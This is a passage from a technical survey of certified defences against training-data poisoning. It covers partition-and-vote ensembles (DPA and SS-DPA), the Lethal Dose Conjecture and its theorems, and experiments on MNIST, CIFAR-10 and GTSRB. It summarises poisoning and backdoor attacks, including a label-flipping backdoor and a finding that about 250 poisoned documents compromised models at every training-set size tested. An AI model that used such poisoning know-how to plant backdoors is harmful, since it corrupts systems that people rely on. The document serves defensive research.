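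Evidence also suggests that less data does not call for a smaller network. Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, trained networks of many widths on subsets of ImageNet, some with only two or three images per class. Networks with four times the usual number of channels did no worse on the smallest subsets, and the width needed for nearly the best performance was about the same with 10,000 images as with 1.2 million. They concluded that shrinking a network to suit a small training set is "neither necessary nor desirable". Square-root scaling therefore saves computation but may reduce accuracy somewhat.

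The effect of the missing updates is harder to judge. Bornschein and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every model the same number of updates, whatever the size of its training set. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) measured the effect directly on a text classifier. With 5% of the data (143 examples) and four epochs, the classifier received 12 updates and reached 74.3% accuracy. Training for 54 epochs gave it about as many updates as training on the full data, and raised accuracy to 76.2%, compared with 86.9% for the full data. Across the subsets tested, longer training closed at most a quarter of the gap to full-data accuracy. It also made the classifier's confidence much less reliable, but that would not matter for DPA, which counts only votes.

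If the same held for ImageNet, lack of data would account for most of the drop. But a text classifier with 143 examples is not closely comparable, and an image network trained from scratch may depend more on the number of updates. The missing control, one base model trained on a sixteenth of the data for 320 epochs, would take only about three hours. Its result would also matter for the choice of k, because a poorly trained pilot model needs more examples to reach the target, which makes n too large and k too small.

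The starting point of 52.53% is also low for this data set. Chrabaszcz and colleagues reached 67.66% in 2017 with a different network, after 22 days of training on one GPU. Better training might raise the accuracy of the base models and the single model by different amounts, so the drop could grow or shrink.

Results from another field suggest that a large loss would remain even with full-width networks. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced SISA, a method for deleting people's data from a trained model. Like DPA, it splits the training set into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions. A deletion then requires retraining only the model whose shard contained the data. On full-resolution ImageNet, with a standard ResNet-50 for both the single model and each shard model, top-1 accuracy fell by an average of 18.76 points from 76.15%, and top-5 accuracy by 16.14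 points from 92.87%. Averaging the models' class probabilities instead of counting votes recovered 1.7 points of top-1 accuracy and 4.4 points of top-5 accuracy. The shard models all used the same training settings and probably had fewer updates than the single model, so this experiment removes only the effect of width.

More recent measurements on easier tasks show how much the number of usable partitions can vary. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) compares SISA with 5, 50 and 200 shards, keeping the network design fixed for each data set. Between 5 and 200 shards, accuracy fell from 83.30% to 81.91% on Adult (census records), from 71.99% to 70.60% on Covertype (forest types), and from 80.73% to 78.56% on SST-2 (sentences from film reviews). Cutting the data per model to a fortieth thus lowered accuracy by about two points at most, on tasks with between two and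 seven classes. A DPA ensemble with 200 partitions could issue certificates of up to 100. Because the comparison starts at five shards, it doesn't measure any accuracy lost in going from one model to five.

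## The Lethal Dose Conjecture and the test with stronger augmentation

Levine and Feizi's best CIFAR-10 ensemble protects the median test image against nine insertions or deletions. That could be a weakness of their method, or it could be close to the most that any defence can achieve with 50,000 images. Wang and colleagues addressed this question in 2022 with the Lethal Dose Conjecture. Suppose the most data-efficient learner for a task needs n clean examples to predict accurately. They conjecture that no defence with a training set of N examples can then tolerate more than order N/n poisoned ones, where "order" means up to a constant factor. (N/n is the data-to-complexity ratio from the ImageNet experiments.)

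The intuition is that if an attacker poisons N/n of the N examples, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average, so the learner can no longer rely on finding a clean sample large enough to learn the task.

### The formal statement

The conjecture concerns one test input at a time. Call the input x₀ and its most probable label y₀.

- Let n be the smallest training set size at which some plausible learner predicts y₀ with probability at least τ, a constant such as 0.9.
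- Then for every N and every plausible learner, there is an attack that lowers the probability of predicting y₀ to 1/C or less, using at most order N/n insertions and deletions on average.

With C classes, a probability of 1/C is no better than a random guess. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data.

The word "plausible" excludes learners that ignore their training data. A program that labels every image "cat" classifies every cat correctly, needs no examples and cannot be poisoned, so including it would make the conjecture false. Wang and colleagues define the plausible learners separately for each task.

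They stated the conjecture for single inputs because some inputs are harder than others. A handwritten 1 is usually easier to recognise than an 8, so it should have a smaller n and withstand more poisoning. DPA's certificates also differ from input to input, so they can be compared directly with the conjecture.

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (2021) had already proved that learning with certificates is possible if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the training set. If it grows in proportion to the training set, an attacker can in some cases raise the error rate to 100%. The conjecture is more specific and puts the dangerous proportion at about 1/n.

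### Why data efficiency limits robustness

Suppose x₀ should get one label if the data come from a distribution U, and a different label if they come from V. A learner that is right in both cases must in effect tell U and V apart. Wang and colleagues proved two theorems about how hard this is. Both use the total variation distance δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that U and V assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

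The first theorem limits what a learner can find out from clean data. For any yes-or-no test applied to n examples, the probability of "yes" under U exceeds the probability under V by at most nδ. The proof uses n pairs of examples, one from U and one from V, matched so that the two differ with probability δ, which is always possible. The chance that at least one pair differs is at most nδ. If none differs, the two data sets are identical and the test gives the same answer on both.

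The second theorem gives the attacker's cost. By changing δN examples on average, an attacker can turn a training set drawn from U into one with exactly the distribution of a training set drawn from V. The attacker uses the same matching and replaces each example with a partner drawn from V. With probability 1 − δ the partner is identical and nothing changes. Afterwards no learner can tell which distribution the data originally came from. (Counting each replacement as a deletion plus an insertion doubles the constant.)

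If δ = 0.01 and N = 50,000, a test that returns "yes" 75% of the time under U and 25% under V needs at least 0.5/0.01 = 50 examples. The attacker can make the two distributions indistinguishable by replacing 500 examples on average. If δ is halved, the learner needs at least 100 examples, and the attacker needs to replace only 250 on average.

### Perfect features still need labels

Wang and colleagues checked the conjecture on three idealised tasks. The first, bijection uncovering, is the most relevant to defences that use pretrained features. It corresponds to having a feature extractor that puts all images of a class in one tight cluster, far from the other clusters, so the learner only has to match labels to clusters. Wang and colleagues consider this the easiest form of classification with C classes.

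Even here, a learner needs a number of labels proportional to C. If the training set contains an example from the test input's cluster, the learner can copy its label. If it doesn't, the learner has to guess among the labels it has not seen, and if at least one other label is missing too, the guess is right at most half the time. The chance that both the right label and one particular other label are missing from n examples is (1 − 2/C)^n. The probability of a correct prediction is therefore at most

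1 − ½ × (1 − 2/C)^n.

To reach 90%, a learner needs at least 8 examples with ten classes and at least 804 with 1,000 classes, or about 0.8C. Simple memorisation reaches 90% with about 2.3C examples, because that many random draws include the right cluster 90% of the time. So n is proportional to C, whatever the exact constant.

The attacker picks a label that the learner would give to x₀ with probability at most 1/C, and swaps it with the correct label throughout the training set. A plausible learner for this task treats labels as interchangeable names, so its predictions swap too, and it now gives x₀ the correct label with probability at most 1/C. The attacker relabels 2N/C examples on average, which is of order N/n, as the conjecture requires.

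The same setting gives a ceiling for DPA. A partition of n random examples contains the test input's class with probability at most n/C. Base models that lack the class spread their guesses over many labels, so they add almost nothing to the vote margin Δ(n), which is therefore at most about n/C. Putting this into the approximation N × Δ(n) / (2n) gives

certificate ≤ about N / (2C).

Smaller partitions cannot raise this limit because the margin shrinks along with n. With n = C, a partition has about a 63% chance of containing the class, and the certificate is about 63% of the limit.

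| Data set | Classes C | DPA limit with perfect features, N/(2C) | Limit as share of training set | Examples relabelled in the swap attack, 2N/C | Best median from Levine and Feizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 3,000 | 5% | 12,000 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2,500 | 5% | 10,000 | 9 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 456 | 1.2% | 1,824 | 23 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 641 | 0.05% | 2,562 | – |

The table treats classes as equally common, which is only roughly true of GTSRB. For a rarer class, the limit is lower and an attack needs fewer changes to the training data.

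On CIFAR-10 the limit is more than 250 times the best median, so better features could in principle help a great deal. The outlook is worse on ImageNet because it has 1,000 classes. Although its training set is much larger, DPA could certify at most 641 insertions or deletions, even with perfect features.

Small labelled data sets reach this limit early. In the Cora-ML example from Gosch and colleagues, with four labels per partition, each of the seven classes would be missing from about (6/7)⁴, or 54%, of the partitions, and better features could not supply the missing labels.

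### Memorisation and overlapping classes

Instance memorisation is the opposite extreme. There are m possible inputs, and the label of one gives no information about the label of any other, so a learner can only memorise. It needs a number of examples proportional to m, because otherwise x₀ is probably missing from the training set. The attacker deletes every copy of x₀, which takes N/m deletions on average.

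Suppose an input makes up one in 10,000 examples, the training set has 50,000 examples and there are ten classes. A learner needs about 22,000 examples to be right 90% of the time, but an attacker needs to delete only five on average. Real tasks may contain some inputs like this, such as unusual images that resemble nothing else in the training set, and no general improvement in the learner would protect them.

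The third task, isotropic Gaussian classification, lies between these extremes. The examples of each class form a round, bell-shaped cloud of the same width around an unknown centre, and the best prediction for x₀ is the class with the nearest centre. Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances from x₀ to the nearest and second-nearest centres. The task is harder when d₂ − d₁ is small, because a small shift in one cloud could then reverse the order. Let δ be the total variation distance between two such clouds whose centres are d₂ − d₁ apart.

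Wang and colleagues proved that a learner needs at least order C/δ clean examples. They also constructed an attack that moves the second-nearest cloud just close enough to x₀ to become the nearest. By the second theorem, this requires replacing a share δ of that class, or δN/C examples. With ten classes, 50,000 examples, clouds of standard deviation 1 and a difference in distance of 0.1, δ is about 0.04 and the attacker replaces about 200 examples.

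### Where noisy labels break the pattern

For the Gaussian task, these two results do not quite prove the conjecture, because they give only a lower bound on n and the conjecture also needs an upper bound. If n is much larger than C/δ, then N/n is much smaller than the size of the attack that Wang and colleagues constructed.

In this example n is larger. Telling apart two bell curves whose centres differ by 0.1, with 75% reliability, takes about 180 examples, whereas the first theorem gives a minimum of only 13. Halving the distance between the centres quadruples the number of examples needed but only halves the size of the attack required. This problem does not arise in bijection uncovering and instance memorisation, because a learner can succeed by memorising order C or order m examples, respectively.

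A simpler case shows that the gap is real. Suppose there is one input with two possible labels, and each training example has the right label 51% of the time. The majority of about 1,140 labels is right with 75% probability, so with N = 100,000, N/n is about 88. But among all 100,000 labels, the right label leads by 2,000 on average. If the learner takes the majority of them all, even an attacker who needs to succeed only half the time, as the formal statement allows, must delete nearly 900 labels on average. If the right label appears 50.1% of the time, the ratio of the attack size to N/n is about ten times larger again, given enough data, so no single constant covers all such cases.

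The conjecture therefore seems most likely to hold for tasks with little or no label noise. Standard image benchmarks mostly fit that description, although some of their images are ambiguous.

### Why DPA comes close to the bound

If the conjecture holds for a task, DPA is the best possible defence up to a constant factor. Suppose the most data-efficient learner reaches a margin of 0.5 with n examples. Used as DPA's base learner, it gives a certificate of about N/(4n), by the same approximation as before. Since no defence can exceed a constant times N/n, replacing the vote with another scheme can improve the certificate by only a constant factor. Wang and colleagues make the same argument for their variant with overlapping partitions.

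The argument also works in reverse, so a defence that clearly beats DPA should contain a more data-efficient learner. Wang and colleagues extracted such a learner from a nearest-neighbour defence.

The constant factor between the size of a successful attack and what DPA can certify can still be large. In instance memorisation it is at most two, since the attack takes N/m deletions and DPA can certify nearly N/(2m). In bijection uncovering, however, the swap attack counts as 4N/C insertions and deletions, which is eight times DPA's limit. On CIFAR-10, a factor of eight would raise the median certified robustness from 9 to 72.

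The n in the conjecture is also not always the best partition size. In the example with 51% correct labels, partitions of 1,140 labels give a margin of 0.5 and a certificate of about 22. With one label per partition, each base model repeats its label, so the margin is only 0.02, but the certificate is 1,000. When errors are independent, many barely informative models can give a better guarantee than a few good ones. This is a more extreme version of what happened on MNIST.

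Real images raise two further difficulties. First, nobody has specified which learners are plausible for a task such as CIFAR-10, and a learner that starts with knowledge from other images may need far fewer examples than one that starts from nothing. Second, nobody knows the most data-efficient learner. A trained network gives an upper bound on n, but a better learner may need fewer examples, so N/n calculated from today's networks may be lower than the true value.

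### Attackers who can only insert

Many real attackers can add examples to a training set but cannot delete any. This restriction makes little difference in the idealised tasks. In instance memorisation, the attacker can insert a wrong label for every correct one, which takes the same average of N/m changes. The learner then has at most a 50% chance of choosing the correct label.

Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, studied an even weaker attacker, who can insert t examples but must label them correctly. Their defence takes a vote over 10t + 1 random partitions, much as DPA does. To keep the share of test inputs that the attacker can target below ε, it needs about dt/ε training examples, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Here d is the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, which measures the family's flexibility as the largest number of points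 it can label in every possible way.

A training set of N examples therefore tolerates about εN/d insertions. Ordinary learning takes roughly n = d/ε examples, so this is again about N/n. Blum and colleagues also found families of classifiers for which every method needs on the order of dt/ε examples. Their voting method works equally well when the inserted labels are wrong, so restricting the attacker to correct labels does not help the defender in the worst case.

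Restricting the attacker to correctly labelled insertions helps in some cases. Suppose the positive examples are the numbers inside an unknown interval, and the learner predicts the smallest interval that contains all the positive examples in its training data. Any correctly labelled insertion either changes nothing or extends the prediction towards the true interval. The attacker can add unlimited examples without causing a new mistake, so there is no lethal dose. For linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, however, Blum and colleagues proved that an attacker with unlimited correctly labelled insertions can defeat any learner.

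### Later theory

The strongest support for the conjecture came later in 2022, when Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues published *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*. They considered an attacker who knows the test input and can replace a share η of the training set. Assuming noise-free labels, meaning that some classifier in the family makes no mistakes, they proved that the lowest achievable error rate against this attacker is of order d × η for the hardest data distribution.

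Hanneke and colleagues' method is close to DPA, with about 7ηN partitions. To keep the error below ε, η can be at most about ε/d, so the number of poisoned examples can again be at most of order N/n. This comes close to proving the conjecture for noise-free labels, but it covers only the hardest distribution for a family of classifiers, while the conjecture covers every task and every test input. The constants in their upper and lower bounds also differ greatly.

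Small amounts of poison can do much more harm when labels are noisy. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the lowest achievable increase in error is then of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and η = 0.01%, √(dη) is 10%, while dη is only 1%.

Achieving this rate requires a randomised learner. The proposed learner picks a classifier at random, strongly favouring those that make few errors on the training set. A deterministic learner can do far worse. If the labels for an input are almost evenly split, an attacker who knows the test example's label can always cause a wrong prediction with a few changes to the training set. DPA has this weakness because it is deterministic, but its certificates reveal it, since an input with a nearly tied vote gets a certificate close to zero. The randomised learner limits the average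 error but does not provide DPA's absolute guarantee for each input.

These results concern the best possible defence. If n stays fixed, the conjecture allows the number of poisoned samples that such a defence can tolerate to grow in proportion to N. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model at every training set size they tested, but their models were trained without such a defence, so the result is compatible with the conjecture. The contrast suggests that ordinary training fails to use most of the robustness that a larger data set could provide.

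*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) gives the most detailed criticism, for attackers who only insert examples and want to lower overall accuracy. The conjecture may be too pessimistic about these attackers because it allows a separate attack for each test input, whereas they need one set of poisoned examples that works on many inputs at once. According to the paper, the best known attack of this kind on CIFAR-10 lowered an undefended network's accuracy from 95% to 81% with 3% poison. By comparison, a DPA ensemble with 500 partitions has a certified accuracy of zero at 0.5% poison.

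That comparison is weaker than it looks because an ensemble of 500 models cannot certify more than 250 changes. Its certified accuracy must be zero beyond that number, however weak the attackers are. The best known attack may also be far from the best possible one.

The paper also points out that the damage an attacker can do depends on which examples the defender will accept, which n does not reflect. This point is harder to answer. In an experiment on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, poisoning raised a linear classifier's error by 2.2 percentage points, and by 4.4 points when the poisoned images could have pixel values up to three times the normal maximum. The clean data, and therefore n, were the same in both cases. The conjecture assumes an attacker who can insert anything, so a defender who screens incoming data may do better than it suggests.

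As of 2026, the general conjecture is unproved. Theoretical work since 2022 supports its scaling for noise-free labels but gives no usable number for any image data set.

### The test with AutoAugment

The advice to look for more data-efficient base learners follows from DPA's formula and does not depend on the conjecture. Wang and colleagues tested the advice with stronger data augmentation, which creates altered copies of training images so that a network trains on more varied examples.

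Wang and colleagues used AutoAugment, a 2019 method whose designers ran an automated search for useful combinations of image operations, such as rotation and colour changes. The resulting sets of rules, called policies, are available ready-made. On CIFAR-10, they tried the policies designed for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet. On GTSRB, they used the one for SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers. They kept the Network-in-Network architecture from Levine and Feizi's experiments, but changed the rest of the training recipe as well as the augmentation.

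| Setting | Baseline | AutoAugment on CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Random crops, plus mirroring on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 or ImageNet policy | SVHN policy |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Batch size | 128 | 16 | 16 |
| Epochs | 200 | 600 | 1,000 |

The baseline learning rate dropped to a fifth of its previous value after 30%, 60% and 80% of training.

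They first trained base models on 1/50 to 1/500 of the data. On CIFAR-10, both policies matched the baseline's accuracy with about half as many images. On GTSRB, the new recipe needed a quarter to a third as many.

They then compared ensembles trained with the new recipe against baselines with 50, 100 or 250 partitions on CIFAR-10 and 50 or 100 on GTSRB. For each baseline, they raised k until the new base models were only about as accurate as the baseline's. This put the whole gain in data efficiency into extra partitions, up to 500 of them on CIFAR-10. At similar levels of certified accuracy, the tolerated attack size roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB, with no loss of clean accuracy.

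If the certified attack size doubles exactly, the ensemble that replaces the 50-partition baseline certifies about 46% of CIFAR-10 test images against 20 insertions or deletions, compared with 19% and 34% for the baselines with 50 and 250 partitions. The median certified attack size would rise from 9 to about 18 on CIFAR-10, and from 20 to more than 60 on GTSRB. These gains are large compared with the roughly five points from changes to the voting scheme, but 18 images are still only 0.036% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

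### How much of the gain came from augmentation

The experiment shows that a better base learner strengthens DPA, but not that augmentation made the base learner better. For a partition of the same size, the network processed three times as many images under the new recipe on CIFAR-10 and five times as many on GTSRB. The batches were one-eighth the size, so the network received 24 times as many weight updates on CIFAR-10 and 40 times as many on GTSRB. The initial learning rate was one-twentieth of the baseline's, so each update was smaller.

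The new learning rate, batch size and number of epochs could matter a great deal for small partitions. With 200 images and a batch size of 128, the baseline makes only about two updates per epoch, or 400 in total, so some of the improvement may have come from training these networks adequately. But longer training on a few hundred images can lead a network to memorise them, and strong augmentation counteracts that, so the two changes may work best together. Wang and colleagues did not report a control that combines the new settings with the old crops and mirroring. They also gave no error bars, although gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

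Lighting may explain part of the larger gain on GTSRB. Histogram equalisation had already helped Levine and Feizi's base models there, and AutoAugment's SVHN policy includes similar changes to brightness and contrast. A defender who already equalises the images might therefore gain less from AutoAugment.

The CIFAR-10 policy raises a separate problem for the proof because its designers found it by searching on CIFAR-10 training images. An attacker who poisoned those images could have changed the policy, and with it every base model. DPA's guarantee requires the augmentation rules to be independent of the data it protects. The ImageNet policy meets that condition and worked about as well, so the result does not depend on using the CIFAR-10 policy.

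With augmentation, a CIFAR-10 base model needed roughly 500 images instead of 1,000 to reach about 56% accuracy. A base model with perfect features would need about eight labelled images to reach the same accuracy.

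## Self-supervised features when only the labels can be poisoned

A base model trained from scratch has to learn from its own partition both how to describe images and which label goes with each kind of description. Only the second requires labels. Levine and Feizi therefore proposed Semi-Supervised DPA (SS-DPA) alongside DPA. In SS-DPA, every base model can learn from all the training images, and only the labels are split up. It works against label flipping but not against general poisoning, because it assumes the attacker cannot change the training images.

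Some attackers can change only the labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) notes that defenders often collect images themselves and have crowd workers or another model label them. The paper describes an attack called FLIP that changes 1,500 of the labels in CIFAR-10 (3%) and none of the images. The resulting backdoor works on 99.7% of test images with the trigger, while clean accuracy drops by only about three points.

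### Sorting, features and small classifiers

The defender sorts the training images by their pixel values, comparing the first pixel, then the second if the first ones are equal, and so on. The defender then assigns each image to one of k partitions according to the remainder when its position in the sorted list is divided by k. Flipping labels cannot change this order, so every image stays in its partition.

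Next, the defender trains a feature extractor on all N images without their labels. This network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features, so that images of similar objects tend to get similar numbers. Finally, the defender trains a small classifier for each partition to predict labels from features, using only that partition's n labels. These k classifiers are the base models, and they vote as in DPA. The certificate's formula is also the same, except that r now counts label flips.

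Flipping labels does not change the set of images, so the partitions and the extractor stay the same. Each flipped label belongs to one partition, so it can change only one vote.

For this to hold, the same images must always produce the same extractor, so Levine and Feizi sort the images and fix the random seeds for this stage too. The labels must not influence the extractor indirectly either. If a defender trained several extractors and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the training labels, a few flipped labels could change which extractor was kept, and that could change every vote.

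DPA has to assign images to partitions with a hash instead of sorting them and dealing them out in turn, so some partitions are larger than others. Uneven sizes lower the average accuracy of the base models, because accuracy improves more slowly as a training set grows. Levine and Feizi measured the effect by running SS-DPA with DPA's hash. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, sorting gave an average base accuracy of 57.65% and a median certificate of 645 flips, compared with 55.04% and 606 flips for hashing. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, sorting raised the median by five flips at most.

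### Learning from images without labels

Levine and Feizi used RotNet to extract features for MNIST and SimCLR for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Both are self-supervised, meaning the network trains on a task whose correct answers come from the images themselves.

Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) introduced RotNet in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*. They rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a network to recognise the rotation. Recognising heads, eyes and tails helps both to detect that a dog is upside down and to distinguish it from a truck. On CIFAR-10, they trained the first two blocks of a three-block Network-in-Network on rotations, froze them, then trained the last block with labels. This network was 91.16% accurate, compared with 92.80% for the same design trained entirely with labels and 72.50% when the two frozen blocks had random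 weights.

SimCLR, a method from 2020, makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. It trains a network to give the two copies similar features and copies of different images dissimilar ones. Levine and Feizi trained an 18-layer network this way for 1,000 epochs. Their base models for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB were linear classifiers, which score each class by a weighted sum of the features.

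### Why the extractor is trained separately

Many semi-supervised methods train on labelled and unlabelled images together in a single stage. If SS-DPA used one of these as its base learner, every base model would process the entire training set, and the total computation would grow in proportion to k. Levine and Feizi describe several such methods as highly effective but avoided them for this reason. Their two-stage method trains the extractor only once, and training all 1,000 linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 then takes about five and a half hours on one GPU.

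*Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (Malek, Mironov and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for keeping training labels private, not for resisting poisoning. Like partitioning defences, it divides the labels into separate sets, trains a model on each and counts the models' votes. Each model trains with FixMatch, which uses both labelled and unlabelled images. The partly trained network predicts a label for a slightly altered image and, if it is confident enough, learns to predict the same label for a heavily altered version.

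On CIFAR-10, with 200 models and 250 labels each, the vote was 90.8% accurate, even though Malek and colleagues added random noise to the vote counts for privacy. SS-DPA reaches 90.33% with 250 models and 200 labels each. The two results are not directly comparable, because the networks differ and the noise lowers the first figure, but they don't suggest that FixMatch has a large advantage at this partition size. FixMatch might help more with fewer labels. Malek and colleagues also trained 800 models with about 62 labels each, but they added too much noise there to show how well the models agreed. Their whole procedure took 1,000 to 1,500 times as much computation as training one network on noisy labels, an alternative they tested.

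Nobody appears to have published poisoning certificates for an ensemble of this kind. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) comes closest. It gives each base model a different set of pixel positions from every image, so an attacker who controls only a few positions can change only a few votes. In one version, each base model also receives only its own share of the labels and treats the remaining images as unlabelled. The paper proves a certificate that covers altered pixel positions and flipped labels together, but it does not test this version or establish whether splitting only the labels would certify more than splitting the images as well. Work on SS-DPA itself, including that of Mohgaonkar and colleagues, has used only two stages.

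### Results on the three benchmarks

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for SS-DPA, with DPA's median at the same k for comparison.

| Data set | Partitions k | Labels per base model n | Average base accuracy | Clean accuracy | Median certified robustness (flips) | Implied margin 2r/k | DPA median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 | 0.81 | 448 |
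| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 | 0.43 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 | 1.00 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 | 0.99 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 | 0.78 | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 96.35% | 97.09% | 25 | 1.00 | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 94.96% | 96.76% | 50 | 1.00 | 4 |
| GTSRB | 200 | 196 | 91.54% | 96.34% | 99 | 0.99 | – |
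| GTSRB | 400 | 98 | 83.60% | 95.80% | 176 | 0.88 | – |

On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 1,000 partitions now lowers clean accuracy only from 90.89% to 89.02%, while the median certificate rises from 25 label flips to 392. With 1,000 partitions, each base model has 50 labels, about five per class, and is right 76% of the time, compared with 56% for a DPA base model trained from scratch on 1,000 images.

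With 250 partitions or fewer, the CIFAR-10 median is limited by the number of base models, since at least half of the test images get a unanimous or almost unanimous vote. (The medians of 25 and 50 in the table are probably one too high. With 50 base models, the tie-breaking rule limits the certificate to 24 for every class except the first, even if the vote is unanimous.)

When the number of partitions rose from 250 to 1,000, the median image kept 79% of its margin, far more than the quarter needed to break even. More partitions would probably have raised the median further, but Levine and Feizi stopped at 1,000. With perfect features, the limit for CIFAR-10 is about 2,500 flips. The FLIP attack uses 1,500 flips, but 1,000 base models can certify at most 500, so these ensembles guarantee nothing against it, although they might resist it in practice.

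Results on GTSRB are similar, with even fewer labels. At k = 400, each base model has 98 labels for 43 classes, or about two per class, and the ensemble is 95.80% accurate. A DPA ensemble with four times as many images per base model reached 55.90%. The median certified robustness is 176 label flips, about a fifth of the number of images in an average class.

Voting improves accuracy less than it did for models trained from scratch. At k = 50 on CIFAR-10, it raises accuracy from 89.06% to 90.89%. All the base models use the same extractor, so if the extractor gives a picture of a cat the features of a dog, most of them will call it a dog. Such shared errors probably explain why clean accuracy stays near 90% whatever the value of k. At k = 1,000, voting adds 13 points because, with so few labels per model, more of the mistakes differ between models and cancel out.

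### A smaller gain on MNIST

On MNIST, the median rose by only 8% with 1,200 partitions and 27% with 3,000. Part of this gain came from the more even partitions. With hashing, the SS-DPA medians were 460 and 606, so the features account for only 12 of the 37 additional flips with 1,200 partitions, and 97 of the 136 with 3,000.

MNIST also offers the fairest comparison of SS-DPA and DPA, because both use the same Network-in-Network design there. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, SS-DPA has a deeper network than DPA as well as unlabelled images to learn from. The deeper network may explain some of the improvement, but probably not much, since a deep network trained from scratch on 50 photographs would still do badly.

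The gain may also be smaller because DPA's base models already do fairly well on MNIST, which leaves less room for improvement. Rotation may also be a poor training task for digits. Gidaris and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell which way up a round object is. A handwritten 0 looks much the same upside down, and an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.

As in DPA, using different random seeds for the partitions made the MNIST ensembles more accurate. At k = 3,000, clean accuracy was 93.90% with different seeds and 91.60% with a single seed. However, average base accuracy was lower, at 57.65% against 59.33%, and Levine and Feizi found no obvious explanation for this. The median was also lower, at 645 flips against 663. Using different seeds made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB, possibly because the base models there are only linear classifiers.

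### One label per base model

Levine and Feizi took partitioning to its limit on an easier task, distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s. They put each of the 13,007 training images in its own partition, so every base model had a single label.

They first divided the images into two clusters without using the labels. They used 2-means clustering, which finds two average images and assigns every image to the nearer one. Each base model has one training image. It predicts that training image's label if the test image is in the same cluster, and the other label otherwise.

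In effect, each training label is a vote on which cluster contains the 1s. The vote has the same margin for every test image, so every prediction is certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the training labels. By the certificate formula, about 12,456 of the 13,007 labels, or 95.8%, must have agreed with the winning assignment. The classifier is 95.5% accurate, and its certified accuracy is still 95.5% at 5,952 flips.

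This is well above the N/(2C) limit for perfect features, which would be about 3,250 here. That limit assumes that a base model with no example of the right class has to guess among many labels. With two classes, the label of one cluster also determines the label of the other, so the limit is N/2. The result therefore doesn't carry over to tasks with more classes. It also depends on the 1s and 7s forming two clusters that closely match the classes.

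### Comparison with randomised label smoothing

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) introduced the earlier certified defence against label flipping. The defence predicts the label that most classifiers would predict if they were trained on many copies of the training set, in which each label is flipped at random with probability q. If an attacker flips a few more labels, the random noise partly hides the difference, so the share of classifiers predicting each label can change only slightly.

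Suppose there are two classes, and a share p of the classifiers would vote for the winner. The certificate is then

r = ⌊−ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q))⌋.

With p = 0.99, this gives 19 flips at q = 0.4 but none at q = 0.1. More noise hides the attacker's changes better but makes the classifiers less accurate, which reduces p.

On CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues reported 50% certified accuracy at up to 175 flips with q = 0.12. In the two-class formula, a certificate of that size requires the losing prediction to have a probability of about 10⁻²³¹, which is too small to establish by sampling any feasible number of trained classifiers. They therefore used linear classifiers fitted by least squares, whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels. This let them bound the probability mathematically without training the noisy classifiers, and it makes the certificate deterministic,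 like SS-DPA's.

SS-DPA's median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 is more than twice as high. Both defences used SimCLR features and linear classifiers, so most of the difference probably comes from the defences themselves. Some may come from the features, since Rosenfeld and colleagues compressed theirs to 128 numbers and the two extractors may not have been equally good.

The comparison on the full MNIST data set is less even because Rosenfeld and colleagues used only 30 features, extracted with a simple statistical method. Their clean accuracy was below 60% and their median was below 200 flips, compared with 93.90% and 645 for SS-DPA with RotNet features. On the task of telling 1s from 7s, however, Rosenfeld and colleagues used features that a network had learned from the other eight digits, while Levine and Feizi clustered raw pixels. Even so, smoothing certified less than 70% of the test images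 at 2,000 flips.

SS-DPA's 2020 results on MNIST also gave stronger guarantees, in every scenario tested, than the newer method in *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025). That method certifies a single network by computing, at every training step, a range for each weight that is wide enough to cover any allowed set of label flips. This takes seconds, while training 3,000 SS-DPA base models takes about eight hours by Levine and Feizi's timings. The newer method used simpler features, so the comparison of guarantees does not isolate the effect of the certificate.

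### What happens if an image can be altered

SS-DPA's guarantee disappears if the attacker can change even one training image. SimCLR compares each image with others during training, so an altered image affects the extractor's weights and therefore the features of every image. This slightly changes the features that all k base models train on, so any of them could vote differently. The proof must cover the case where they all do, so the certificate is zero.

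Sorting creates a second problem, because inserting an image halfway through the order moves every later image to the next partition. Each partition then keeps about half of its old images and gets the rest from its neighbour. Assigning images by hash would prevent this, but the extractor would still depend on every image.

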